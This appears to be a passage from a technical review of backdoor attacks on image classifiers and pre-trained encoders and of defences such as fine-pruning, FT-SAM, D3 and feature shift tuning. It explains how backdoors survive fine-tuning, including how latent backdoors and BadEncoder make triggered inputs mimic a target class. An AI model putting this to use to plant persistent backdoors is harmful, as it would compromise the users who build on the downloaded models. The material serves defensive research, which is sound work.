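Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, ran an experiment that is harder to square with dormant neurons. They took CIFAR-10 networks with eight different backdoors and tried fine-tuning, pruning the quiet neurons, and doing one after the other. The defender had 5% of the clean training data. These are the success rates for six of the attacks:

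| Attack | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.7% | 97.2% | 0.8% |
| WaNet | 1.3% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Blended | 82.2% | 99.3% | 8.3% |
| LF | 93.9% | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| SSBA | 90.0% | 98.5% | 20.3% |
| Label-consistent | 10.8% | 99.7% | 78.7% |

Pruning alone left all six backdoors working almost perfectly, even though it lowered clean accuracy by nine points in the BadNets network and twelve in the Blended network. Those backdoors can't have depended on the neurons that were least active on clean images. Yet pruning made the subsequent fine-tuning far more effective against Blended, LF and SSBA. A plausible reason is that the pruned networks made mistakes on clean images, which produced large gradients during fine-tuning. Sha and colleagues had the same idea when they used a high learning rate to disturb the network. This doesn't explain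 the label-consistent attack, where pruning first made fine-tuning much less effective.

Zhu and colleagues also ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changed their output, then measured each neuron's gradient on a batch of clean images. The gradients were tiny for all 512, with no clear difference between the neurons most involved in the backdoor and the rest. If the backdoor neurons were dormant, their gradients would have been near zero while the other neurons had larger ones. The test covered only one batch and one layer, but the result fits the simpler explanation that the network already classifies clean images well and has little left to learn from them.

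The neurons that responded most to the trigger tended to have a larger weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) than other neurons, and fine-tuning hardly changed it. In one network backdoored with the Blended attack, 100 epochs of fine-tuning left the norms nearly the same and lowered the attack's success rate only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

Their remedy, FT-SAM, combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation. In ordinary training, the gradient comes from the network's current weights. FT-SAM first changes the weights, within a set limit, in the direction that most increases the loss on clean images. It calculates the gradient there, then goes back and applies that gradient to the original weights. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that minimise

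max L(w + ε), taken over all allowed changes ε,

and it allows bigger changes to bigger weights. The disturbed network makes more errors on clean images, so the gradients are larger, and they are largest for the neurons most involved in the backdoor.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 95.7% without a defence. Fine-tuning reduced it to 38.8%, fine-pruning to 21.7% and FT-SAM to 2.5%, and none of the three lowered average clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the average success rate was 41.8% after fine-tuning, 21.0% after fine-pruning and 1.2% after FT-SAM. But clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 56.4% to 52.2% with FT-SAM and to 48.2% with fine-pruning.

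FT-SAM shrinks the large weights, but this doesn't prove that large weights preserve a backdoor. It also changes weights throughout the network much more than plain fine-tuning does, and that alone might be enough to remove the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning that doesn't go far enough

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, think backdoors survive mainly because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights far enough. On their account, the attacker's training leaves the network in a region of weights where both the clean loss and the backdoor loss are low, and fine-tuning stops before leaving that region. Liu and colleagues had anticipated this in 2018, when they pointed out that a backdoor could survive if weights close to the received ones worked well on clean data but still contained the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before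 fine-tuning.

To test their account, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four backdoored networks on all the clean data and drew a straight line from the received weights, θ_init, through the fine-tuned weights, θ_ft:

θ_t = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init).

At t = 0 this is the received network, at t = 1 the fine-tuned one, and at t = 2 one moved twice as far in the same direction. Between 0 and 1, the clean loss fell steadily, while the backdoor loss rose for BadNets but stayed low for WaNet, SSBA and Input-aware. Somewhat beyond 1, the backdoor loss climbed sharply for those three attacks too, and their success rates dropped, with little harm to the clean loss. Fine-tuning had moved the network in a useful direction, but not far enough.

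Their mathematical explanation starts where the first-order formula gives out. If the attacker has trained the backdoor to a minimum of its loss, then G_bd is zero and so is the first-order term. The next term depends on the curvature of the loss:

L_p(θ_t) − L_p(θ_init) ≈ (t²/2) dᵀHd.

Here d is θ_ft − θ_init and H is a matrix that describes how the backdoor loss curves in each direction. At a minimum of the backdoor loss, the loss can't curve downwards, so dᵀHd is never negative. Moving twice as far in the same direction raises the loss about four times as much. But the curvature can be zero in some directions, and under this approximation a network that moves only in those directions keeps its backdoor.

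Distance-Driven Detoxification, or D3, deliberately moves the network away from where it started. It trains the network to minimise

−d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ max(0, L_b(θ) − ε),

where θ_s is a chosen part of the weights, d is now its distance from the values the defender received, and L_b is the clean loss. The first term rewards distance. The second is a penalty that applies only when the clean loss exceeds a limit ε, and λ sets its size. Wei and colleagues used a limit of 0.1, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 90%.

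They measure distance only in the linear layers, to reduce overfitting to the small clean dataset, and they hold the overall size of those weights fixed. If the size could change, training could greatly increase the distance just by doubling the last layer's weights, which doubles every score without changing any prediction.

With 5% of the clean data, D3 left lower success rates than either plain fine-tuning or FT-SAM on each of these attacks:

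| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 96.1% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 89.7% | 17.1% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| LF | 99.3% | 78.4% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Input-aware | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.06% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. But when Wei and colleagues quadrupled the penalty to protect accuracy, the Blended network's clean accuracy rose by half a point and its attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 23.4%.

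If the low-loss region protects a backdoor, widening that region should make fine-tuning less effective. Wei and colleagues trained backdoored networks to sit in flatter parts of the loss, at three increasing levels of flatness. After plain fine-tuning, the BadNets attack success rate was 26%, 33% and 71%, compared with 1.5% in the ordinary network. This fits the explanation, but the other attacks don't follow the pattern. Blended backdoors ended with success rates between 72% and 83%, lower than the 96% that remained after fine-tuning the ordinary Blended network, and WaNet hardly changed. D3 kept the success rate below 3% in every case.

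### Distance isn't enough

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, also think that fine-tuned networks stay too close to the original. They slightly fine-tuned a network with an SSBA backdoor, then used only clean images to train a curve of networks connecting the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. The networks along the curve kept a low backdoor loss.

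Peng and colleagues' own method relies on the fact that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the neurons, along with their connections, rearranges the network's weights without changing its output for any input. Peng and colleagues reorder a copy of the backdoored network so that its layers match the original as badly as possible, then train a curve between the two on clean images. Networks near the middle of the curve lose the backdoor along with some clean accuracy. A second curve back towards the original network restores much of that accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they repeat the process three times.

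The reordered copy computes the same function as the received network, so its backdoor works exactly as well, even though its weights can be very far from the received ones. This rules out the simplest version of the distance explanation, in which distance itself removes the backdoor. More likely, the network loses the backdoor because it has to pass through weights that no longer suit clean images, and it relearns its task there from data without the trigger.

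The method left the Blended attack with a 12.5% success rate on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the training data was poisoned. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it left the attack with a 6.4% success rate at the same poisoning rate, but accuracy on clean data dropped from 84.9% to 75.9%.

### Later tests of the remedies

Peng and colleagues also retested fine-pruning and FT-SAM, and neither did as well as in the original papers. The results for Blended show how much the same defence can vary. All of these experiments gave the defender 5% of the clean training data:

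| Experiment | Poisoning rate | Left by fine-pruning | Left by FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.3% | 11.6% |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 49.5% | 29.6% |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 69.7% | 49.4% |
| Peng and colleagues, ImageNet100 | 1% | 69.2% | 82.0% |

The first two rows are the most surprising. Both groups used BackdoorBench's settings, the same type of network and the same poisoning rate, but fine-pruning removed nearly all of the backdoor in one experiment and almost none in the other. Plain fine-tuning was just as inconsistent against Input-aware, leaving 65.9% for Zhu and colleagues and 1.7% for Wei and colleagues. Neither paper explains the gap. Abad and colleagues found that fine-pruning is the third most common baseline in papers on backdoor defences, so part of the apparent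 advantage of many new methods may depend on how well fine-pruning happened to work in the experiments that tested them.

With 1% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, FT-SAM left attack success rates below 2% for BadNets and SSBA and at 11.7% for LF, but the label-consistent attack still succeeded 39.4% of the time. On ImageNet100, LF still succeeded about 70% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by about a point or less in these tests, which suggests that FT-SAM may not have changed the larger networks enough to remove the backdoors.

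How a network was originally trained affects how well fine-pruning works too. Xu and colleagues trained BackdoorBench's BadNets networks with a constant learning rate instead of the usual one that falls towards zero. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation then removed the backdoor in 15 of 33 attempts, compared with all 33 when the rate fell as usual.

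## Why a backdoor can survive when only the classifier layers are updated

Most of the experiments so far fine-tuned the whole network, but many users download a network, freeze the feature extractor φ and train only the classifier w, because this is quick and needs little data. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regula Sub-rosa* that tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended training only the last layer.

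A frozen extractor gives a triggered image the same features before and after fine-tuning. The backdoor therefore survives if the updated classifier weights w still give those features the highest score for the attacker's class. Whether they do depends on how the trigger changes the features. It can activate a feature that clean images never use, or it can give an image the features of another class, and clean training has very different effects in these two cases.

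### A network with three features

Suppose φ turns each image into three numbers, and w sorts images into two classes, A and B. The column of w is (1, 0, 0) for class A and (0, 1, 5) for class B.

| Image | Features | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Clean B | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| A with a trigger that adds an unused feature | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 5 |
| A with a trigger that gives it B's features | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 |

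The network classifies both clean images correctly. The 5 in B's column has no effect on their scores, because the third feature is zero in both. Either trigger makes the network classify a picture of A as B.

### When the trigger uses a feature that clean images lack

The trigger in the third row adds 1 to the third feature and changes nothing else. The planted weight of 5 then gives class B a score of 5, while class A scores 2.

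When w is fine-tuned on clean images, every change to it is a combination of their feature vectors. The third feature is zero for every clean image, so the weight of 5 gets no gradient, just like the outgoing weight of a dormant neuron. Because φ is frozen here, the trigger is also certain to keep activating the third feature.

Clean training can still defeat this backdoor without changing the planted weight of 5. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so training on clean A images keeps widening A's lead over B. The lead starts at 2, which gives class A a probability of 88%. The trigger reduces the lead by 5, so triggered images return to class A once the lead on clean images passes 5, a probability of 99.3%. With one clean image per class and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent reaches that point in about 360 steps. But the gradients shrink as the lead grows,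 so overcoming a planted weight of 10 would take about 55,000 steps.

Weight decay does shrink the weight of 5, but slowly. With a decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.01, it would need about 180,000 steps to bring the weight below 2, or about 18,000 with momentum. It would work 30 to 70 times faster at the learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7 that Min and colleagues used for the classifier alone.

Re-initialising the classifier is a more direct remedy because it replaces the 5 with a small random number. Clean images can't train this number either, so it barely changes. Suppose the new third weight is 0.05 for class B and −0.02 for class A. The trigger then adds only 0.07 to B's score relative to A's, which is far too little to change the prediction once the network has learned to separate the classes.

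However, the effect of those random weights also depends on how strongly the trigger activates the feature. If the trigger raised the third feature by 100 instead of 1, the same two weights would shift the scores by 7. The network might then misclassify the image, but the random weights, rather than the attacker, would determine which wrong class it output.

### When the trigger gives an image another class's features

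The trigger in the last row of the table changes the features of A from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0), which are the features of a clean B. The classifier's only input is these features, so it must give the triggered A and the clean B the same scores. Any classifier that labels the clean B correctly will therefore also label the triggered A as B.

This is true even if the user replaces the attacker's w with one trained from scratch. A classifier with several layers has the same problem because it also receives identical inputs for the two images. More clean data doesn't help, because clean pictures of B train the classifier to output B whenever it receives (0, 2, 0), which is also the input it receives for the triggered picture of A.

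Nor is the problem that training stops too early. When φ is frozen and w is a single linear layer, cross-entropy with weight decay is a strongly convex function of w, so gradient descent with a suitable learning rate approaches the one best classifier from any starting point. In the example, with equal numbers of clean A and B images and a weight decay of 0.0005, the best columns are approximately

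A = (1.76, −1.76, 0) and B = (−1.76, 1.76, 0).

The third weights are both zero, so the backdoor that relied on the unused feature is gone. But this classifier gives class B a probability of 99.9% whenever the features are (0, 2, 0), including when the image is a triggered A. The convex theorem of Li and colleagues applies here, and fine-tuning does reach the classifier that honest training would have found for these features. This offers no protection because the backdoor is in the features.

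The match doesn't have to be exact. The best classifier in the example switches from A to B where the first two features are equal, so the trigger only has to move the features of A more than halfway towards those of B. More generally, let g be the amount by which a clean B image scores higher for B than for A, and let d be the distance between its features and those of a triggered image. A linear classifier will still prefer B to A for the triggered image if

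d < g / ‖w_B − w_A‖,

where w_A and w_B are the two columns of w. The right side is the distance from the clean B image to the boundary between the classes. A wide margin is normally a sign of a good classifier, but here it also means that a less accurate imitation of class B is enough.

Pruning is also less useful against this backdoor. In the example, a defender could remove the backdoor that relies on the third feature by switching that feature off, which wouldn't affect any clean image. But when the trigger produces (0, 2, 0), the only feature to switch off is the one the network uses to recognise class B.

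Real triggers can do some of both, activating neurons that clean images rarely use while also moving the other features towards the target class. One way to separate the effects is to freeze φ, train a new w on clean data and see what the trigger still does. If the trigger only causes scattered errors, the backdoor probably relied on unused features. If triggered images are still classified as the target class, their features must overlap with that class's features. Several experiments have run this kind of test, although most had another purpose.

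### From American to Swedish traffic signs

The earliest example is a 2017 transfer experiment by Gu and colleagues. They started with the American sign detector they had trained to give a random wrong label to any sign with a yellow square on it. They froze its convolutional layers, expanded its output from three classes to five to match a Swedish dataset, and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with an American detector that had no backdoor.

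| Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the honest detector | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 points |
| From the backdoored detector | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |

About 11 points of the drop are therefore due to the backdoor. On clean signs, the backdoored network was slightly more accurate than the one without a backdoor, so a user who checked its accuracy would have had no reason to suspect it.

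The effect varied between classes. Mandatory signs lost 22 points when they had the square, compared with 5 in the honest network. Warning signs lost 23 points, but the honest network also lost 17 on those, so the backdoor doesn't account for most of that drop.

The backdoor was much weaker after the transfer. In the American network, it had reduced accuracy on signs with the square to 1.3%. Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of that network that fired only when the square was present. The same neurons fired in response to the square in the Swedish network, as expected, because the layers that compute their activations were frozen.

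Gu and colleagues don't explain why the effect was only partial, but the example with the unused feature suggests a reason. The new fully connected layers started with random weights. Clean Swedish signs hardly activated the backdoor neurons, so training would have barely changed the weights attached to those neurons. When the square appeared, the neurons would have raised or lowered the class scores by arbitrary amounts, changing the predicted class for some signs but not others.

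This would also explain why the errors had no particular target. The American backdoor never had a single target class, and in any case the old three-class output layer no longer existed.

If random weights carry the effect, making the backdoor neurons fire more strongly should cause more errors. Gu and colleagues did this by multiplying the input weights of those neurons by a factor k before the transfer:

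| k | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

Accuracy on signs with the square fell steeply, as expected. (The 25% drop in the paper's abstract is for a strengthened backdoor, not the original.) But accuracy on clean signs fell too, which suggests that the neurons aren't completely inactive without the square. At k = 100, the network was 13 points less accurate on clean signs than the honest network, and a careful user would probably reject it. The gap between clean and triggered accuracy stopped growing at about 28 points, so further strengthening mostly damaged the network.

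### An encoder that imitates the target class

BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues, modifies the encoder so that triggered images have features similar to those of a reference image from the target class, while clean images keep roughly the same features as before. The attacker never tampers with the user's classifier or training data.

The users in these experiments trained classifiers with two hidden layers on top of the frozen encoder for 500 epochs. The classifiers started from random weights and the training images were all clean, so the attack's success rates of 95% and above can't have come from weights planted in w.

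Jia and colleagues also ran an experiment that tests the explanation more closely. If the attack works through overlap, triggered images should go wherever the new classifier puts the reference picture. They tried three different pictures of trucks as the reference, with truck as the target class:

| Reference picture | Did the new classifier recognise it as a truck? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
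| First truck | yes | 99.73% |
| Second truck | no | 11.64% |
| Third truck | no | 0.23% |
| All three together | yes, for at least one | 99.24% |

The attack worked only when the classifier classified a reference picture correctly. When Jia and colleagues dropped the attack's requirement that clean images keep their old features, the classifier became much less accurate and misclassified the reference picture. The attack's success rate fell to 9.1%, about what a clean encoder would give.

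The clearest demonstration used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP can classify pictures without any further training. For each class, a text encoder turns a phrase such as "A photo of a truck" into a list of numbers, and the model picks the class whose list is most similar to the image's features. These lists serve as w, so the user doesn't train w. Jia and colleagues altered only the image encoder, so the attacker had no influence over w either. On traffic signs, 99.8% of triggered images were classified as the target class, compared with 2.0% for the original CLIP. On STL10, the rates were almost 100% and 10.1%.

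Sha and colleagues then compared the two ways of fine-tuning a BadEncoder network, using an encoder moved from CIFAR-10 to STL10. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when they trained only the new classifier. When they also trained the encoder, for one epoch, the success rate fell to 12.7%, close to the 10.4% that Jia and colleagues measured for a clean encoder on the same task.

Both versions used a learning rate of 0.0003, so the large steps that help super-fine-tuning don't explain the difference. Whole-model fine-tuning also updated the encoder. The overlap between triggered images and trucks existed only in the encoder, and clean STL10 images give no training signal to preserve it. The new classifier also began with random weights, which would have sent large gradients back into the encoder during the first epoch. Sha and colleagues didn't separate these influences, but they found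 that whole-model fine-tuning removed the backdoor within an epoch for every pair of datasets they tried.

One result from Sha and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they moved an encoder from STL10 to CIFAR-10 and trained only the classifier, the backdoor's success rate was 0.2%, while Jia and colleagues had reported 98.5% for the same pair of datasets. Sha and colleagues conclude that BadEncoder isn't stable across datasets.

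A rate of 0.2% is too low to be explained by the backdoor's removal. With a clean encoder, 12.3% of triggered CIFAR-10 images landed in the target class, mostly because they belonged there. Even if Sha and colleagues left those images out of their test, ordinary errors should have put about 4% of the others in the target class. The trigger probably still had a strong effect but sent images to a different class. The third truck produced almost the same rate, 0.23%, because the classifier had misidentified the reference picture. The same thing may have happened here, although neither group tested it. If so, the backdoor survived classifier-only fine-tuning.

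### How many layers have to change

Yao and colleagues used feature overlap two years before BadEncoder, in *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. Their attack targets a class that the downloaded network doesn't yet have. For example, the network might recognise celebrities, and the target might be an employee of a company that will later adapt the network to recognise its staff.

The attacker needs some pictures of the target person and uses them to alter the network so that any face with the trigger produces that person's features at a chosen layer. The output layer has no class for that person, so the released network can't misclassify anyone as them. Yao and colleagues call this a latent backdoor. The company completes the backdoor when it adds the employee as a class and trains on clean photographs. The new classifier learns to connect those features with the employee's name,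 so it gives that name to anyone wearing the trigger.

Yao and colleagues state the principle as a lemma. Let K_t be the layer at which triggered images match the target class. If the user freezes every layer up to and including K_t, the layers above it receive nearly identical inputs for triggered images and for genuine pictures of the target. Those upper layers will therefore give nearly the same outputs for both, however the user trains them. So the backdoor works better as the new network gets better at recognising the target. This is the same argument as in the (0, 2, 0) example, applied to an internal layer instead of the final features.

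They tested it on four tasks, training only the last one or two layers:

| Task | Layers trained | Attack success rate | Accuracy, backdoored source | Accuracy, clean source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | last 1 of 4 | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | last 2 of 8 | 100.0% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | last 2 of 16 | 100.0% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | last 1 of 16 | 100.0% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

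The iris network is a particularly hard test because the original network recognised faces. With the backdoored source network, accuracy on clean inputs was as good as with a clean source network on every task except faces, where it was almost six points lower. That drop would be a warning sign to anyone with a clean network for comparison.

The attack's success depended on how closely the features of the triggered images matched those of the target class. When Yao and colleagues used one picture of the target instead of several, the average success rate fell to 47% on digits, 70% on traffic signs, 79% on irises and 92% on faces. One picture is a poorer guide to the features of a whole class, so the triggered images presumably ended up further from the other pictures of the target. The trigger's design also affected success. Before altering the network, they calculated a pattern that already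 produced features similar to the target's. When they used random patterns on traffic signs instead, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time.

They then varied how much of the face network the user trained. They had planted the backdoor at the 14th of its 16 layers:

| Layers trained by the user | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 16th only | 100% |
| 15th and 16th | 100% |
| Any layer before the 14th | 0% |

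The lemma explains the first two rows, where the user left the overlap untouched, but it doesn't predict the zero in the last row. The backdoor would survive a change to an early layer if the change were small enough to keep the triggered features on the target's side of the boundary. In this network, ordinary fine-tuning evidently moved them across it. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (Shin and Park, 2024) likewise describes latent backdoors as less effective when the user fine-tunes more layers.

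However, Yao and colleagues found that accuracy on clean inputs fell as they trained more of the earlier layers on the same amount of data. People often freeze most of a network because they have too few examples to train all of it without overfitting. They are also likely to follow the instructions that come with a downloaded model, where an attacker can recommend freezing the layers that contain the backdoor.

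A user also can't know which layer the attacker chose. Yao and colleagues couldn't plant the backdoor much earlier than the 14th layer, because the early layers of the face network output about 25,000 numbers per image and the optimisation often failed to converge. They thought an attacker with more data and computing power might be able to do so. Training the last three or four layers might therefore stop the attack they tested but not a stronger one.

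Fine-pruning was a poor substitute. The attack's success rate began to fall after Yao and colleagues had removed a quarter of the neurons, but clean accuracy was below 11.5% by the end of the process. This would be expected if the network uses the same features to classify triggered faces and genuine pictures of the target.

When Jia and colleagues adapted the latent backdoor attack to pre-trained encoders, it had lower success rates than their own method, BadEncoder. Sha and colleagues left latent backdoors out of their experiments because the attack had performed weakly in their tests. These results don't affect the lemma, which applies once the features overlap, however the attacker achieved that.

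### A case where training every layer wasn't enough

An experiment on watermarks shows that unfreezing the feature extractor isn't always enough to remove a backdoor, although the results for BadEncoder and latent backdoors could suggest that it is. Developers sometimes plant a backdoor in their own network as a watermark, so that they can later prove the network is theirs. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) did this with 100 abstract images, each with a randomly chosen label, such as "automobile". These images don't share a trigger, so the network has to learn each one separately. The developer later checks whether a suspect network gives the images the same labels.

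The researchers put the watermark into CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, then tried four ways of removing it with clean data. They trained either the last layer alone or all the layers, each time either keeping the existing last layer or re-initialising it. A watermark included in training from the start survived all four attempts, with roughly the same accuracy on the abstract images.

It survived when the last layer was re-initialised and retrained with everything else frozen, which suggests feature overlap. The new layer was trained only on ordinary photographs, so it would be very unlikely to assign so many abstract images their training labels unless φ gave them features similar to those of real automobiles, ships and so on. Ordinary training on mislabelled images can therefore produce feature overlap, even without an attack designed to do so.

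Watermarks added to an already trained network were less durable. On CIFAR-100, re-initialising the last layer and training the whole network greatly reduced their accuracy. This may be because a network trained with the abstract images from the start builds its features around them, while an already trained network can learn them with smaller changes that are easier to undo.

They also moved the networks to new tasks, training every layer, and then put the old output layer back to see whether it still recognised the abstract images:

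| Transfer | Abstract images still given their assigned label | Same test, original network without a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL10 | 72% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 to STL10 | 62% | 1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 24% | 0% |

So φ had changed, but for many of the images it hadn't changed enough for the old output layer to give a different answer.

These networks differ from the BadEncoder ones in several ways that could explain why training every layer had such different results. The fine-tuning used the final learning rate of the original training (about 0.001 for the CIFAR networks), and the task stayed the same in the four removal tests. Both conditions make large changes to the features less likely. Memorising 100 separate images may also affect φ differently from learning to respond to one patch. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues,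 2025) cites later work in which fine-tuning removed most watermarks of this kind, so the durability seen here is not a general rule.

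## When retraining only the classifier layers does remove a backdoor

No amount of training on the classifier layers removes a backdoor whose trigger gives an image the target class's features, but not every trigger does that. Min and colleagues found that the result of retraining these layers depends heavily on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned.

They planted BadNets, Blended, SSBA and label-consistent backdoors in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. The defender had 1,000 clean images, 2% of the training set, and used them to train either the linear classifier or the whole model.

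At poisoning rates of 10% and above, training only the classifier reduced the success rate of all four attacks to below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. It did better than whole-model fine-tuning on both measures. At a 5% poisoning rate, it removed the label-consistent backdoor but failed against the other three, and at 1% and 0.5% it failed against all four. Min and colleagues saw the same pattern in two larger networks and on traffic signs.

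So the more heavily poisoned networks were easier to clean. Li and colleagues had similarly found that, in networks that keep changing, raising the poisoning rate beyond a certain point made backdoors disappear sooner.

### Which layers have to change

Min and colleagues then compared several kinds of fine-tuning at the two lowest rates. These are averages over the four attacks at 1% and 0.5%:

| What they trained | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
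|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.94% | 94.68% |
| Classifier only | 90.91% | 94.35% |
| Whole model | 74.36% | 92.61% |
| Whole model, with a re-initialised classifier | 52.60% | 93.64% |
| Feature extractor only, with a frozen random classifier | 15.11% | 91.81% |

(The paper's text gives larger improvements for the last two rows than its table supports.)

The last row is the most direct test of which layers matter, because only the feature extractor φ can change. If φ still gave triggered images the features of class B, any classifier that recognised genuine B images would also label the triggered images as B. The low success rate therefore means that φ no longer gave triggered images those features.

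The backdoor survived better when w could train as well. If w can learn, the network can lower its loss by fitting the new classifier to the old features, so φ doesn't have to change much. With w frozen, the network can't lower its loss this way.

The test is slightly confounded because it also discards the attacker's classifier. Min and colleagues first tried training the feature extractor φ with the original classifier w frozen, and report that the features didn't change enough. They think the original classifier limited the change.

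Forcing the feature extractor to fit a random classifier lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 2.9 points. On Tiny ImageNet, with a pre-trained Swin Transformer, it removed the attacks almost completely but cut accuracy from 85.2% to 71.5%. It also didn't always work. The label-consistent attack at a 1% poisoning rate still succeeded 65% of the time on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, the average success rate across all attacks was 43.9%, and Blended backdoors still succeeded 82% to 96% of the time. Success rates on traffic signs also rose again as training went on. Whether changing the feature extractor removes a backdoor evidently depends on how it changes.

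### Separate and entangled features

Min and colleagues explain the effect of the poisoning rate by how the network represents triggered images. In their account, a heavily poisoned network gives triggered images features that are separate from those of genuine target-class images. A lightly poisoned network mixes, or "entangles", the two sets of features, so retraining w can't separate them.

They don't establish why this happens. One possible reason is the number of poisoned images. At a 10% poisoning rate, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 of them, as many as a whole class, compared with 500 at 1%. With 5,000, the network may gain from treating them as a group.

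The update formula for w shows why separation would help. When φ is frozen and there is no weight decay, training on clean images x_i changes a triggered image's score for class c by

Σ_i a_ic φ(x_i) · φ(x_trig).

Here x_trig is the triggered image, and a_ic is the sum of the learning rate times (1[c = y_i] − p_c) over all steps that used image i. For class B, a_ic is positive if clean image i belongs to B and negative if it doesn't. The product φ(x_i) · φ(x_trig) measures how much the two images' features have in common.

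If triggered images resemble clean B images in the classifier's input, the clean B images dominate the sum and training raises the triggered images' scores for B. This may be why classifier-only fine-tuning made the attacks slightly more successful on average. For example, SSBA's success rate at a 1% poisoning rate rose from 79.5% to 82.4%. If the triggered images occupy their own region, clean images from other classes can lower the triggered images' scores for B.

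But if a triggered image had no features in common with any clean image, every product would be zero and its scores would not change. The removals at high poisoning rates therefore mean that clean images did share some features with triggered ones, unless weight decay removed the backdoors. The shared features could belong to the dog or ship underneath the trigger, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason for the removals. In the heavily poisoned network that Min and colleagues plotted, triggered images of all classes clustered together, which suggests that their features retained little of the original picture.

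Those plots use t-SNE, a method that places images with similar features near each other on a flat page. Min and colleagues plotted half of the CIFAR-10 test images for two networks with the Blended backdoor. The triggered images formed a group apart from the target class at a 10% rate, but were mixed in with it at 1%.

A t-SNE plot is reasonable evidence about which images are neighbours, but it distorts distances and reduces the 512 features of a ResNet-18 to two dimensions. Two groups that overlap in the plot might still be easy for a linear classifier to separate using all 512 features. The plots also cover only one attack, so they don't show that entanglement explains the results for BadNets, SSBA or the label-consistent attack.

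The fine-tuning results are better evidence of separation than the plots. If a retrained linear classifier recognises genuine B images and rejects triggered ones, the features must be separable. But a classifier trained only on clean images might fail to separate the two groups even if their features are separable, because nothing in its training data required it to.

### Feature shift tuning

Min and colleagues wanted to change the features as much as extractor-only tuning does without losing so much accuracy. Their method, feature shift tuning or FST, re-initialises w and trains the whole model to minimise

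L_b(θ, w) + α⟨w, w_original⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w_original‖.

L_b is the loss on clean data, θ now stands for the weights of the feature extractor only, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The inner product ⟨w, w_original⟩ multiplies each classifier weight by the value it had in the received network and adds the results. It is large if the new classifier weights point in the same direction as the old ones, and negative if they point in the opposite direction.

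The penalty pushes w away from the attacker's classifier, while the clean loss requires the network to keep recognising dogs and ships, so φ has to give clean images features that the new w classifies correctly. Triggered images aren't in the training data, so nothing makes their features move with those of class B. Unlike in extractor-only tuning, w can also adapt to the clean data, which helps preserve accuracy.

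After each step, FST rescales w to its original length. Without this norm constraint, training could lower the penalty without limit by making w longer in the direction opposite to w_original.

On CIFAR-10, FST took ten epochs. Min and colleagues tested it on 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, all at 5% or below:

| Method | Average success rate | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
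| No defence | 87.81% | 94.06% |
| Whole model, re-initialised classifier | 43.90% | 93.43% |
| Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation | 22.09% | not comparable |
| Extractor only, frozen random classifier | 11.75% | 91.50% |
| FST | 0.52% | 93.07% |

(For sharpness-aware minimisation, the paper prints an average clean accuracy of 90.07%, but its own rows average 92.07%.)

FST left an average success rate of 0.41% on traffic signs and 0.19% on Tiny ImageNet. With only 50 clean images, it still kept success rates on CIFAR-10 below 2% overall. It was less reliable on VGG19, a network with several classifier layers. Applying the penalty to the last layer alone failed there, so Min and colleagues applied it to all the linear layers. This left an average success rate of 6.2%, but an attack designed to keep triggered and clean features mixed still succeeded 45% of the time. Even when the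 success rate is low, the network may still be able to relearn the backdoor quickly.

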